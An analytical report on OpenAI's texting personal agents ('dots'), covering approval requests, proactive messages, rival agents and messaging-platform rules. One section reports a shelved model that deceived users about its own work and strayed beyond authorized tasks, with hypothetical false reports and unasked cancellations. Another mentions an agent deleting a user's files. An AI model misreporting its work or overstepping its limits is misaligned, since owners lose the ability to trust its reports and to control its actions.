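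If the dot asked about all 600 actions, 597 would be fine, and after a few days most owners would press "approve" without reading, as they do with a website's terms and conditions. The requests would then do more to protect OpenAI from complaints than to protect owners from errors.

Extending the same example shows how much the owner's attention matters. Suppose two of the 20 daily actions are serious, meaning they cost money, affect other people or are hard to undo. Suppose too that an owner who gets 20 requests a day catches one error in five, while an owner who gets two a day reads them properly and catches four in five.

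| | Dot asks about everything | Dot asks only about serious actions |
|---|---|---|
| Requests in a month | 600 | 60 |
| Share of errors caught, when the dot asks | 20% | 80% |
| Minor errors that get through | 2.2 a month | 2.7 a month |
| Serious errors that get through | One every 4 months | One every 17 months |

On these assumptions, asking about everything catches a few more trivial errors but lets through four times as many serious ones. This result depends on the guesses about attention. If people read the six-hundredth request as carefully as the first, asking about everything would be safer, though the owner would have to do much of the dot's work.

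OpenAI has made a similar argument about Codex, which works in a sandbox and needs permission to act outside it. OpenAI says a team of expert agents "cannot halt production every few minutes" to wait for a person to authorize a routine web request. In a mode called Auto-review, a separate agent reviews these requests instead. It considers the user's intent, the agent's environment, the security policy and the action's likely impact. OpenAI reports that Codex sessions in this mode stop for a person roughly 200 times less often than with manual approval, and that the reviewing agent approves around 99% of requests.

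The 99% figure indirectly supports the objection. If the reviewer is right about most of those requests, a person in its place would see about 99 harmless requests for every one worth stopping, and few people stay alert under those conditions. But OpenAI was measuring a reviewing agent, not how often people approve requests without reading them. The figure also comes from programming, where mistakes are often easy to reverse. A reviewing agent can judge whether a command might delete a database, but it is less able to judge whether a cheerful two-line reply will hurt an owner's sister.

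There is a little evidence from people too. Todoist's help page has an answer for customers who want to turn off ChatGPT's requests to approve every change, so some of them must find the requests tiresome. Voorhees didn't find a new dot's requests annoying, and became comfortable giving it more access as they came. But those requests were for access to tools, and came in the first few days. Repeated requests to approve a routine action, such as sending a calendar invitation, may feel different.

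A dot should probably ask before it spends money, contacts people outside the household, deletes things or shares private information, and include the details in its request. For most other tasks, it can act first and list what it did. Owners can look through that list in the Activity view, which is more practical than searching the conversation. When Voorhees tried dots in the first week, ChatGPT's search didn't cover the dot's thread, so finding something from earlier in the day meant scrolling back.

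### Casey Newton's first afternoon with a dot

*OpenAI connects the Dots* (Newton, 2026), a column in Platformer, a newsletter about technology companies, is one of the earliest independent accounts of a dot at work. Newton had received access only a couple of hours before writing the column, and the dot, a blue cloud named Kicker with googly eyes, did other jobs in the background as Newton wrote.

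Most of those jobs were office work. Kicker turned down an invitation to a radio show that clashed with something else, drafted an email to a lawyer about a new vacation policy, and answered questions from a bookkeeper. Newton then asked what else needed doing. Kicker used the transcript of a team meeting to write an agenda for the next one and prepared notes for a panel Newton was moderating that weekend. With Newton's permission, it also emailed a speaking agent about a possible scheduling conflict in November.

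The hardest job was filling out a form for an insurance broker, who wanted facts about a new office building that Newton didn't know offhand, such as the number of floors and whether it had fire sprinklers. Kicker found the lease, searched city websites, checked budget documents and asked Newton follow-up questions. It answered all but two of the broker's questions.

Newton was more impressed with dots than with the other agents in the column, and called the product highly capable and intuitive. But Newton also warned that such an agent requires a massive amount of trust, and said that waiting to adopt one is completely reasonable. Newton disclosed being engaged to someone who works at Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors, which if anything makes the praise more credible.

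The test is good evidence that a dot can do varied, tedious work using the documents in a person's accounts. It is much weaker evidence about errors, because it lasted only two hours and Newton doesn't describe checking Kicker's answers against the building. It also took place inside ChatGPT, a month before the texting beta, so it can't show how well a dot would do the same jobs by text.

Newton mentions giving permission for the email to the speaking agent, but doesn't say whether Kicker also asked before it declined the radio show. It may have asked, or it may have treated the request to decline as sufficient permission. Either would be reasonable, but an owner would want to know which to expect.

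The insurance form also shows a limit of approvals. Looking up sprinklers is only reading, so the task doesn't need the owner's consent until somebody sends the form. But a wrong answer could cause trouble years later if the insurer checked it after a fire. An approval at the end would help only if Newton reviewed each answer, and Newton didn't know the answers, which was the reason for delegating the form. In a case like this, the owner should ask the dot where each answer came from and check the two or three most important ones against the lease.

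### The model behind the approvals

Approvals work best for catching honest mistakes. When a dot asks whether to send a refund request, the owner decides mostly from the dot's description of what it found and what it will do. If that description is false, even a careful owner may approve the wrong thing. The model's honesty and its habit of staying within the task therefore matter as much as the number of approvals.

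On September 28, the day before it launched dots, OpenAI announced that it was shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. The model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which examine whether a model does what its developers and users intend. According to Newton, one reason was that it regularly deceived users about what it had and hadn't done. The Wall Street Journal reported that it also had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorized to do.

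Either fault would be serious in a dot. A dot that falsely reports "I sent the refund request" leaves its owner waiting for an answer while the store's deadline passes. A dot asked only to find a cheaper internet plan might also cancel the existing one, because it had access to the account and the new price was better. The owner would have granted the access and assigned the task, but never agreed to the cancellation.

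At the launch, OpenAI's executives, including chief executive Sam Altman, made a point of reassuring people that dots would run on GPT-6 Astra. By Newton's account, the company considers that model much better aligned than the one it abandoned. This is somewhat reassuring, since OpenAI evidently tested for these faults and was willing to cancel a release over them. But "much better" than a model that regularly deceived its users is a low standard, and the comparison doesn't show how often GPT-6 Astra misreports its own work.

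GPT-6 Astra was also still new, as OpenAI (2026) had introduced it on September 3, less than four weeks before dots. It was better at coding, research, computer use and complex work with many steps. These improvements make a dot more useful and probably reduce ordinary blunders such as clicking the wrong button, but they don't make it more honest. OpenAI rejected the newer GPT-6.1 Astra because of its behavior.

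None of this reveals how the dots of December behave, because they may have moved to GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November.

Owners can still protect themselves against false reports by looking for evidence that didn't come from the dot. A store will usually send an email to confirm a refund request. A purchase appears on the card statement, and a canceled appointment disappears from the dentist's booking page. Each check takes a minute, which is too much trouble for every errand but well worth it for a $300 refund.

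## When a dot should text first

A proactive message is one that a dot sends without a new question or request from its owner. For example, a dot might text "Your television is $300 cheaper today. Should I ask for a refund?" while its owner is making dinner.

Other texts from a dot can look like proactive ones. A reminder to call Mom on her birthday isn't proactive, because the owner chose the subject and the day. A late reply isn't proactive either, because an owner who texts "Has the store answered?" at noon and hears back at four was expecting the reply. An app notification is only a way to announce a message, and the ChatGPT app could use one for any of these.

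Some requests are harder to classify. "Let me know when my package is delivered", an example in OpenAI's *Scheduled tasks in ChatGPT*, specifies the subject of the message but not when it will come. ChatGPT turns this request into a monitoring task that checks the person's Gmail every hour and notifies them only when there is news. Sood similarly describes a dot's proactive texts as updates on something the owner has asked it to watch or work on. OpenAI's own description, updates that "may be relevant", also covers texts on subjects the owner never mentioned, which are the hardest to get right.

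### What prompts a dot to text

| Trigger | How the dot finds out | Possible text |
|---|---|---|
| A watched price | It keeps checking the store's page | "The gray sweater is down to $62." |
| An event in a connected app | The app sends a signal, or the dot sees the change when it next checks | "Your landlord wants to move Thursday's visit to Friday." |
| A finished task | It completes the work | "I found three apartments within your budget." |
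| The dot's own judgment | It compares information from several places | "You haven't invoiced the magazine for your last article." |

On the day it launched dots, OpenAI also let supported plugins start a ChatGPT automation when something changes in a connected app. Dots may well use the same signals. A dot that relies on regular checks instead will notice some events late, and that delay is acceptable for an update about a sweater but not for a canceled train.

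A dot can use its own judgment through a feature OpenAI calls proactive research. When its owner isn't working with it, the dot reads the connected apps and looks for ways to help, as *Who OpenAI's always-on agents work for* (Reynar, 2026) explains. The research uses read-only tools, so it can't change anything in those apps. *OpenAI Dots Run Read-Only Research When Nobody Is Asking* (Southern, 2026) adds that dots can run scheduled checks between conversations.

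The invoice in the table comes from one of OpenAI's launch examples. An early tester's dot detected that the tester had forgotten to bill a publication, prepared the invoice, and sent it once the tester approved. No app would have sent an alert, because there was no event to trigger one. The dot had to infer that the tester had done the work, that such work is normally invoiced, and that no invoice existed. An assistant that can do this is much more useful than a price alert, but it can also be wrong in many more ways. For example, the tester might have written the article as a favor or billed for it from another account.

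On November 19, OpenAI extended proactive suggestions to health. A dot can propose another time for a workout that conflicts with a meeting, or remind its owner about preventive care based on connected medical records. It is unclear whether these suggestions can arrive by text. If they can, a reminder about a colonoscopy could appear on the owner's lock screen, where other people might see it.

### A text among messages from friends

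In 2024, several users reported that ChatGPT had started a conversation with them, and one posted an exchange in which it asked how their first week at high school had gone. OpenAI called this a bug, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI says ChatGPT messaging first was a bug, not a new feature*.

A year later it became a product, when OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Pulse* (2025) announced a preview in which ChatGPT did research on its own and brought people updates based on their chats, their feedback and connected apps such as a calendar. Adam Fry, who led the product, told Platformer that it was meant to work in the background and then select a set of updates for each day. Pulse delivered them each morning, and OpenAI promised users full control of how and when ChatGPT prompted them, according to BGR's *OpenAI Debuts ChatGPT Pulse, A New Way To Start Conversations With AI*.

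A dot's texts have no such timetable, and they arrive in the user's messaging app, which is more personal than the ChatGPT app. A busy person can ignore a red badge on the ChatGPT icon for a week. But people tend to look when the messaging app buzzes, because it might be a daughter who has missed her bus. Turning off the ChatGPT app's notifications wouldn't stop the texts, because they don't come through that app.

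This is an advantage when the news is urgent. An owner at an airport doesn't have to open ChatGPT, or even remember that the dot is watching the flight, to learn that the gate has changed. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business when Pulse launched, makes a broader case for unprompted help in *A new paradigm of proactive, steerable AI*. Simo writes that the best human assistants understand a person's goals and don't wait for instructions, but only wealthy people have had them. Axios' *With new app, ChatGPT prompts you* (2025) notes that many newcomers to chatbots don't know what to ask for. An assistant that messages first helps them most, because they wouldn't have known to ask.

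A good human assistant knows when the boss is in a tense meeting or at a funeral, and keeps the news about the dishwasher until later. A dot can read a calendar, but many reasons to leave someone alone aren't on it. Axios points out that not everyone will want a proactive chatbot, and mentions Clippy, the animated paperclip that offered unrequested help in Microsoft Office.

Another concern is that a dot's texts may serve OpenAI's interest in getting customers to use its products more, rather than the customers' own interests. A message from a friend is rarely an advertisement, and people read it with their guard down. OpenAI already schedules some messages that users didn't request. According to an OpenAI help answer, connecting a financial account to ChatGPT may automatically create a "Weekly finances update" task. The update may be useful, and users can easily pause or delete it.

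TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new Dots feature launches in the UK and EU today* reports that OpenAI has also partnered with British companies, including Tesco, John Lewis and the price comparison site MoneySuperMarket, so that dots work smoothly with their services. There is no sign that partners can influence what a dot suggests, and people in Britain can't text their dots. But an owner who gets an unprompted text about a cheaper energy supplier can reasonably ask why the dot chose that supplier.

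A useful text may also reach only one of the people who need it. Reynar, whose company sells its own software for office workflows, gives the example of a vendor's email that changes a contract's renewal date. The dot can tell its owner, but it can't text the colleague who has to cancel the contract by the new date. The owner has to pass the news on or ask the dot to email the colleague.

### The arithmetic of false alarms

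Even an accurate dot can send mostly useless texts, because few of the items it reads are worth texting about. Suppose it reads 200 items a day, such as emails, calendar changes and prices, and two of them matter. If it texts the user about 90% of the items that matter and 3% of the rest, it will send an average of about two useful texts and six useless ones a day.

The dot then sends an average of 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 useful texts and 0.03 × 198 = 5.9 useless ones a day. The owner gets about eight texts a day, of which 23% are useful. The dot correctly ignores 97% of the unimportant items, but there are 99 of those for every item that matters, so most of its texts are still useless.

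| Important items caught | Unimportant items flagged | Texts a day | Useful share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3% | 7.7 | 23% |
| 100% | 3% | 7.9 | 25% |
| 90% | 0.5% | 2.8 | 65% |
| 70% | 0.5% | 2.4 | 59% |

Cutting wrong flags from 3% to 0.5% nearly triples the share of texts that are useful, while catching every important item barely improves it. These rates are made up, and OpenAI hasn't published real ones for dots, but the pattern holds whenever important items are rare.

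A dot that texts only when it is fairly sure will usually miss more things that matter, and the last row shows it missing 18 a month instead of six. Its owner may still see more of the important items, because people tend to ignore a contact who is usually wrong. Matuschak, a software researcher who tried an earlier, unrelated app also called Dot, wrote that a few weak suggestions would be enough to make him start ignoring its proactive messages. If an owner ignores half the texts from a dot that catches 90% of important items, only 45% of those items get through. The more cautious dot gets 70% through if its owner reads everything it sends.

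Let *p* be the probability that an item matters, *V* the benefit of learning about it now instead of in a summary the next morning, and *C* the harm done by the interruption. A text is worth sending when *pV* is greater than *C*, so a dot should text first only when *p* is greater than *C*/*V*.

Suppose an interruption takes two minutes of the owner's attention. If a new flight might clash with a meeting, and finding out tomorrow would mean two hours of rebooking, the dot should text even if the chance of a clash is only 2%. If a table might have opened up at a popular restaurant, and missing it would waste ten minutes of searching, the dot should text only if the chance that the table is open is at least 20%. If the store will refund the difference on the television for another ten days, the owner loses nothing by waiting until morning, so the dot should put the refund in the summary instead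 of texting, even though $300 is worth more to most people than the table.

Importance alone is therefore a poor reason to interrupt someone. A dot should consider how much its owner would lose by waiting, which is often nothing. Pulse's single morning briefing suits most of what a dot notices, and texts make sense for the few things that can't wait until morning. OpenAI could combine the two, though it hasn't said that dots follow any such rule.

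### Dan Shipper's test and later accounts

Dan Shipper, who writes for the technology publication Every, used a dot named Boo for several days before the launch. *Vibe Check* (Shipper, 2026) describes how Boo filters incoming emails and Slack requests so that Shipper can sort through them without opening the inbox. Boo's best catch came when Shipper was rescheduling a flight. It warned that the new time would conflict with a meeting request in Slack that Shipper hadn't read.

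This is close to an ideal case for a dot to text first. The dot combined facts from two places, and changing the plan would have been harder once Shipper had booked the new flight. But Shipper was already dealing with the flight, so the warning hardly interrupted anything. The example is good evidence that a dot can detect a conflict, but weaker evidence that it can choose a good moment to text someone who is busy with something else.

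Shipper still found the dot too buggy to recommend. Permission problems and dropped messages were frequent, and the dot often couldn't connect to the browser inside the ChatGPT app. Shipper and Boo both got confused about whether Boo should work on its own computer, in that browser, or in a separate ChatGPT thread it was managing. Voorhees, who tried a dot the same week, was happier with its permission requests. Shipper expected OpenAI to fix many of the problems quickly and advised most readers to wait a week or two.

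Dropped messages are a bigger problem for an assistant that writes first. Someone who asks a question and gets no answer notices and asks again, but an owner who doesn't get a flight warning has no reason to suspect that one is missing. Linq's delivery reports could reveal a text lost on the way to the phone, but not one that the dot never passed to Linq.

Despite the bugs, the dot became Shipper's main way of using ChatGPT. Such habits are useful, but they can turn into dependence. Suppose 60 important items arrive in a month. An owner who reads their own inbox and catches 80% of them misses 12, while a dot that catches 90% misses six. If the owner keeps reading and the two make independent mistakes, only about one item gets past both. If the owner stops reading because the dot seems reliable, they miss six. That is still better than 12, but a careful person who used to miss three would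 be worse off.

Accounts from December are more positive about the dot's initiative. TechRadar's Graham Barlow writes that the best thing about having a dot is what it does without being asked, and that it had already spotted something Barlow had missed. In *ChatGPT Dots*, Hoeijmakers (2026), who already used AI with access to documents, correspondence and a calendar, describes reading OpenAI's introductory email several times without understanding what was new. After a few days with a dot, Hoeijmakers was getting a clearer sense of how it differed from most AI tools, where the person starts the conversation and decides when to come back to it.

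None of these people was testing texts from a dot. Shipper and Voorhees wrote about dots a month before the beta began, Barlow was covering the launch in Britain, and Hoeijmakers set up a dot in a business workspace, which the beta doesn't cover. Sood's article describes the texting beta but doesn't review it. Someone could enjoy a dot's discoveries in an app, where they go looking for them, and still dislike getting the same discoveries as texts.

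Stories about good catches also don't show what share of a dot's messages are useful. That requires knowing how many weren't worth sending, and people are less likely to write articles about those. An owner can get a better answer by counting the dot's proactive texts for a week and noting how many they were glad to get before the next morning.

### Frequency, quiet hours and stopping the texts

OpenAI's announcement of the texting beta doesn't mention a setting for quiet hours or for how often a dot may text. The notification menu for ChatGPT's scheduled tasks offers push notifications, email or both, but not texts.

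Owners can instead tell the dot when to text, since it is supposed to learn how they like to work. A useful instruction would be "Text me only about things that can't wait until tomorrow. Send everything else in one message at 8 a.m." This is better than "text me less", which doesn't specify what to drop. The instruction might work more reliably in Custom Rules, the feature for standing preferences, but it is unclear whether these rules cover the timing of messages. Either way, the dot still has to judge what can wait.

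An owner can silence a dot through the phone's settings, without relying on the dot's judgment. Both iPhones and Android phones can silence a single conversation, or silence everything on a schedule except chosen contacts. An owner who has saved the dot as a contact can therefore silence it from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. and still hear from family. But these settings silence urgent texts along with trivial ones, so the owner wouldn't hear a 2 a.m. message about a canceled 6 a.m. flight.

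| What the owner does | Effect on the texts | Effect on the dot's work |
|---|---|---|
| Asks the dot to text only about urgent things | Fewer, if the dot judges well | Continues |
| Silences the conversation on the phone | They arrive without a sound | Continues |
| Turns off Texting in the dot's profile, if the option is there | They should stop | Should continue in ChatGPT |
| Pauses the dot | They should stop | Stops |
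| Replies "STOP" | They may stop | Unclear |

Pausing the dot is the surest way to end the texts, but also the most drastic, because a paused dot won't watch the price of the television either. Owners turn texting on in the dot's profile, so that is the natural place to look for a way to turn it off, though OpenAI's announcement covers only how to turn it on.

Replying "STOP" is a familiar way to end texts from a company, and Linq supports such keywords on its phone lines. But the word is ambiguous when sent to a dot. An owner who sees that the dot is about to order the wrong sweater may text "stop" to prevent the order. If Linq or OpenAI treats that as a request to end all texts, the owner may hear nothing more and won't know whether the dot still ordered the sweater. Texting "Don't buy the sweater" is safer, and the Activity view in ChatGPT will show what the dot did next.

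## Other agents reached by text and who controls the channels

A dot's owner can stop its texts, and so can Apple, the companies that run RCS, and Linq. OpenAI lost one messaging channel in January 2026, when ChatGPT stopped being available on WhatsApp. Other companies' agents depend on many of the same channels as dots, and their experience is the best available guide to how likely a dot is to keep its access.

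### Poke, Muse, Instinct and OpenClaw

Poke is an assistant from The Interaction Company of California, a startup. Muse, from Meta, and Instinct, from a startup of the same name, are closer to dots because each has its own cloud computer. OpenClaw is open-source software that people install on their own computers.

| Agent | Channels | Price | Who can use it | Texts first? | What it can act on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
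| Dot | iMessage and RCS, besides ChatGPT and Slack | From $100 a month with texting | Pro subscribers in the US, for texting | Yes | Connected apps, websites, purchases |
| Poke | Apple Messages, WhatsApp, Telegram | Unclear | People in all regions | Yes | Email, calendar, reminders, connected apps |
| Muse | Muse app, WhatsApp | Free, with $20 and $100 monthly plans | People in the US, at launch | Yes | Connected apps, websites, purchases |
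| Instinct | iMessage, WhatsApp, email, phone calls | Free in early access | People with an invitation | Yes | Connected apps, websites, purchases, calls to businesses |
| OpenClaw | WhatsApp, Telegram, iMessage and others | Free software, but the user usually pays for the AI model | Anyone able to install it | If the user sets it up to | Whatever the user opens to it |

Poke does the least of the five. According to its welcome page, it can read, search and draft emails, schedule meetings, set reminders and search the web, and it can do more through connected apps. The page gives no price. These features may be enough for someone who wants help with an inbox, but the television errand also requires watching a store's website for weeks, and nothing on the page suggests that Poke has its own computer for that.

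Muse is the nearest match to a dot. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) describes an agent that keeps working after its user closes the app, makes suggestions unprompted, and asks before it sends an email or buys something. A second agent, Sentinel, must approve anything Muse sends to the internet. According to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026), users can limit a permission to one task, service, transaction or period of time, and Meta's executives share the concern that users who get too many requests will approve them reflexively.

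Meta also plans to release a version called Muse Confidential VM later in 2026. It would encrypt the user's data and conversations with a key that only the user holds. This would give Muse an advantage over dots, because Linq and OpenAI can read what an owner texts to a dot. It is unclear whether the protection would cover messages sent through WhatsApp as well as the Muse app.

Instinct goes furthest in imitating a human assistant. Dotson (2026), in *Everyday personal AI assistant startup Instinct raises $1B at $10B valuation*, describes an agent that uses its own phone and computer to book restaurants, make doctor's appointments and sort out bills. It can also make plans and exchange files with the Instinct agents of trusted friends and coworkers. A dot in the texting beta can text only its owner. This makes it worse at arranging a group dinner, but it also means a friend's agent can't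 text it misleading information.

A call to a restaurant also involves a person who never signed up for an AI agent. Since August 2, 2026, EU law has required providers to make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI, unless it is obvious (Constantin, 2026, *Instinct raised $1B at $10B for an AI agent that rings restaurants*). The rule protects the restaurant's employee as well as the customer. Instinct hasn't said whether it operates in Europe. A dot's owner is unlikely to mistake its texts for a person's, since the owner created the dot.

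It is slightly unclear how much Instinct relies on an app. Huxiu's *个人Agent公司Instinct完成10亿美元C轮融资，估值100亿美元* (2026), an interview with founder Noah Shinn on a Chinese technology site, reports that Instinct has no separate app and that people reach it by text, phone and email. But Instinct's privacy policy covers Mac and mobile apps. Both could be true if people use the apps mainly to give the agent access to their devices and talk to it elsewhere.

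OpenClaw's user controls the computer, the model and the channels, and has to maintain all three. The agent can send iMessages through the Messages app on the user's Mac, without a provider like Linq. Its creator, Peter Steinberger, joined OpenAI in February 2026 to work on personal agents. Oman Observer's *Meta rolls out AI agent that can send emails and book travel* (2026) calls OpenClaw popular with developers but not yet widely used. Its risks help explain why more people don't use it. Axios reports that Summer Yue, a Meta employee, posted about an OpenClaw agent deleting files from her Mac after she gave it access to her email. If this can happen to someone who works at an AI company, most people are better off with an agent that has built-in limits.

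### Who pays for an agent that is free

Shinn estimates that an agent that works all day uses 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as a chatbot that waits for questions. Instinct keeps costs down by running background work in batches and using its own system to run models.

OpenAI has had the same problem. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) reports that in November the company stopped relying on GPT-6 Astra for everything dots do and began choosing models according to what each task requires, starting with GPT-6.1 Terra. OpenAI says that GPT-6.2 Sol, released later that month, costs about one-seventh as much as GPT-6 Astra on the harder everyday tasks. It says such savings allowed it to bring dots to the $20 plan.

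Instinct is free for users, and Shinn plans to charge businesses a commission on transactions, much as Apple Pay does. He rejects advertising because an agent that depends on it would manipulate its users. That is a good argument against ads, but commissions create a similar conflict of interest. A company that earns commissions on hotel bookings has a reason to make its agent favor hotels that pay them, and little reason to make it suggest free alternatives such as staying with a relative. Travel already accounts for about half of the transactions Instinct handles, which are running at an annual rate of more than $1 billion.

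Muse has no advertising either, and Meta says it doesn't share Muse conversations with its ad systems. But Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, told Axios that the company is exploring ways to make money from commerce. A paid subscription reduces a company's incentive to steer people's purchases but doesn't remove it. Someone comparing a $100 plan with a free agent therefore has reason to ask who else pays when the agent buys something.

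Smaller companies charge subscriptions too. An agent called folk, which people can message on iMessage, Telegram and WhatsApp, costs $20 or $100 a month. Plus subscribers who want to text an agent without upgrading to Pro have several alternatives, but none starts with their ChatGPT memory.

### 1-800-ChatGPT

OpenAI first let people reach ChatGPT through an ordinary phone number in December 2024. People in the US could call 1-800-ChatGPT from any phone, even one that couldn't run apps, and people in other countries could message the same number on WhatsApp. Neither required a ChatGPT account. According to PhoneArena's *You can now call ChatGPT on the phone (in the US)*, the idea came from a company hack week, and callers got 15 free minutes.

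The service was much simpler than a dot. ChatGPT answered questions but didn't text later with unprompted follow-ups, and it had no access to the user's inbox or calendar. Users therefore didn't need to trust it as much, and a stranger who borrowed the phone could learn little from it.

ChatGPT left WhatsApp on January 15, 2026. For a while, OpenAI's help page offered only phone calls. According to a newer version of the page, ChatGPT is available on WhatsApp again in the EEA (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). OpenAI determines eligibility by the country code of the person's WhatsApp number, and the return may be gradual.

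People with EEA numbers can message 1-800-ChatGPT, while people with US and Canadian numbers can call it, with 30 free minutes a month. Texting a dot is limited to the US. An American visiting Rome may therefore be texting an agent that has information about their hotel booking, while an Italian there is texting a chatbot without that kind of information.

### WhatsApp's rule against chatbots

OpenAI left WhatsApp after Meta revised the terms of WhatsApp's business service in October 2025 to exclude companies whose main product there is a general-purpose AI assistant. An airline could still use AI to answer questions about baggage, but OpenAI couldn't offer ChatGPT. The rule applied to existing services from January 15, 2026.

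Meta argued that it had built the service for businesses to talk to their customers, and that chatbots produced far more messages than it had planned for. But its own assistant, Meta AI, remained available in WhatsApp, so competition authorities had to ask whether Meta was protecting its servers or using a popular messaging app to help its AI product.

In December 2025, Italy's competition authority ordered Meta to suspend the rule during its investigation. The European Commission opened a separate investigation the same month, and in February 2026 it told Meta it intended to impose interim measures, temporary orders meant to prevent lasting harm before a final decision. In March, Meta offered to let rival assistants use WhatsApp in Europe for a year, for a fee. None of the regulators' actions was a final ruling that Meta had broken the law.

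OpenAI gives no reason for ChatGPT's return to WhatsApp, but its return in the EEA and not everywhere suggests that pressure from the authorities led to it. The return shows that a closed channel can reopen, but people who relied on ChatGPT in WhatsApp had already gone months without it.

Some agents are available on WhatsApp outside Europe. Poke lists it as a channel, and Neely (2026), in *Instinct invite*, writes from Sydney about using Instinct through iMessage, WhatsApp and email. It is unclear what terms these companies have with Meta, or whether both connect through its official service.

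### Beeper Mini and Apple's approval of Poke

Apple had closed off its own network two years earlier. Beeper Mini, released on December 5, 2023, let Android users send iMessages from their own numbers. It registered a number with Apple's identity service as if the phone were an Apple device, encrypted each message on the phone, and sent it directly to Apple's servers.

Apple blocked the method within days, saying it relied on fake credentials and exposed users to spam, phishing and metadata leaks. Beeper found workarounds, but Apple blocked those too, and within a few weeks Beeper stopped trying to get around the blocks.

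Beeper had a good reply on security. At the time, texts from iPhones to Android phones usually went by SMS, without end-to-end encryption, so Beeper Mini made those conversations harder for outsiders to read. But Apple would have had to trust software it hadn't approved to identify itself accurately, and spammers could have copied the method.

In early June 2026, Apple approved Poke for Messages for Business, its official channel for companies. AppleInsider (2026) calls Poke the first third-party AI agent officially available through iMessage. 9to5Mac's *Apple’s Messages app on iPhone now has a third-party AI agent* describes this as a workaround, because Apple designed the channel for people to contact businesses, not for personal assistants.

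Poke had already been on iMessage without that approval. More than a year before Apple's decision, Linq (2025) described Poke as a customer that treated iMessage as its main interface. Poke had relayed about 100 million messages by the time of the approval, according to iGeeksBlog (2026), citing TechCrunch. This is some evidence that Apple tolerates agents on Linq's ordinary-looking numbers, at least for a time, but weaker evidence that it will continue to do so now that it can offer them an official channel.

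Poke's maker pays Apple a per-user fee to use the official channel, co-founder Marvin von Hagen told TechCrunch, but he didn't disclose the price. According to Shopifreaks' *Poke becomes the first AI agent on Apple’s Messages for Business* (2026), von Hagen described the fee as well below what Meta charges agents on WhatsApp, and approval took a couple of months. These details come from one satisfied customer, so another company might get different terms.

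There is no known announcement that Apple has approved dots. Poke's case shows that an agent can have a registered business account, which makes it a little more likely that dots use one. But it doesn't change the earlier argument that a single Linq connection for iPhones and Android phones would be simpler.

### What a fee does to an agent that texts first

The way a channel charges may matter as much as the amount. For example, one messaging company might charge $1 a month for each user, while another charges 5 cents for each message an agent sends. These prices are invented because Apple's aren't public and other companies' terms vary.

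| Agent's texts | Monthly cost at $1 per user | Monthly cost at 5 cents per text |
|---|---|---|
| One summary a day | $1 | $1.50 |
| Eight texts a day | $1 | $12 |
| Twenty texts a day | $1 | $30 |

At 5 cents a text, an agent that sends eight texts a day would use up more than half of a $20 monthly subscription on texting fees alone. Its maker would have a strong reason to combine most updates into one message. Many users would like that, but the agent might also leave out a flight warning to save money. With a fee per user, extra texts would cost the company nothing, so it would have less reason to avoid annoying users with them.

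A per-user fee seems better for agents, because the agent can then decide whether to text based on what the owner would lose by waiting rather than what the message costs. Useless texts then need some other limit, and the most natural one is the owner's ability to silence or leave the conversation.

### Spam, security, cost and competition

Spam is the easiest argument for platform owners to make to the public for restricting agents. Unwanted texts reduce the value of an app people use to hear from their families, and AI makes it easy to write thousands that look personal. But a dot texts only the person who turned the feature on. The risk of spam justifies checking who a sender is and whether people asked to hear from it, but not excluding agents that pass those checks.

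Apple has a serious security argument against apps that pretend to be Apple devices, because its network relies on identifying real devices. Meta's security argument against ChatGPT was weaker, since OpenAI was using a phone number that WhatsApp had verified. Dots are closer to Poke if they use a business account, but if Linq connects in a way Apple hasn't approved, they are closer to Beeper Mini than OpenAI's careful language about safety would suggest.

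Messages cost money to carry, and a chatbot may exchange more of them with one user in an afternoon than a shop does with a customer in a year, so it is fair for a platform to charge for them. That cost justifies a fee better than it justifies a ban. But a platform that runs its own assistant has a reason to set the fee too high, and agent makers can't easily tell whether Meta's fee covers the cost of the messages or is meant to make Muse look cheap.

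Agent makers say that people should be able to choose their assistant, just as they choose a bank or a dentist. The main reply is that they still can, because ChatGPT has an app and Telegram accepts many bots. This is partly convincing, because people can use a different app for an agent without persuading anyone to join them, whereas leaving WhatsApp means losing touch with friends who stay. But using a different app is less convenient, and convenience is the main reason to use an agent that texts first.

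The fairest arrangement would be for the platform to publish its conditions and charge its own assistant the same fee as other agents, at least in its accounts. Apple's approval of Poke is a step towards published conditions, and European pressure on Meta may lead towards equal fees, but neither gives OpenAI much certainty yet.

### How dots could lose a channel

| Company | How it could stop a dot's texts | Earlier example |
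|---|---|---|
| Apple | Block the sender or withdraw an approval | Beeper Mini in 2023 |
| Google or a mobile operator | Filter the sender or suspend business messages | Google's suspension of RCS advertising in India in 2022, after complaints of spam |
| Linq | End the contract, change the terms or suffer an outage | None known |

Apple's decision would affect only iPhone owners, and an operator's might affect only its own customers. Linq is the one company whose failure could cut off everyone in the beta. It also serves Poke, Lindy, Ollie and other agents, according to Linq's *Build Conversational Messaging for Apps & Agents*. If one of those agents sent spam and Apple responded by blocking Linq's lines generally, dots could stop texting too.

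The same concentration gives Linq some protection, because blocking it would upset the users of many products at once, and OpenAI is large enough to complain loudly and pay for an alternative. OpenAI could apply for its own business account with Apple or find another provider for RCS. Either would take time, as Poke's wait of a couple of months shows.

A blocked messaging channel would disrupt dots less than it would some rivals. OpenAI holds a dot's memory, plugins and unfinished tasks, and the owner can still reach the dot in ChatGPT. Poke and Instinct rely much more on conversations in other companies' apps, so a block could cut them off from their customers.

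Owners should still prepare for texts to stop without warning. If they keep ChatGPT's own notifications on and ask the dot to send anything urgent both there and by text, they are more likely to see it.

### US rules on automated texts

The main US law on automated texts is the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991. It requires companies to get a person's consent before calling their mobile phone with an autodialer, a machine that calls many numbers automatically. The FCC has long treated texts as calls under this law. A person can sue for $500 per violation, or up to $1,500 if the sender broke the law knowingly.

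An agent that texts its own owner faces little legal risk under the rules on autodialers. In *Facebook v. Duguid* (2021), the Supreme Court held that an autodialer must use a random or sequential number generator. A dot doesn't use one, because it texts a number its owner gave it. Even if a court decided otherwise, OpenAI could argue that the owner consented by opening the dot's profile and selecting Texting.

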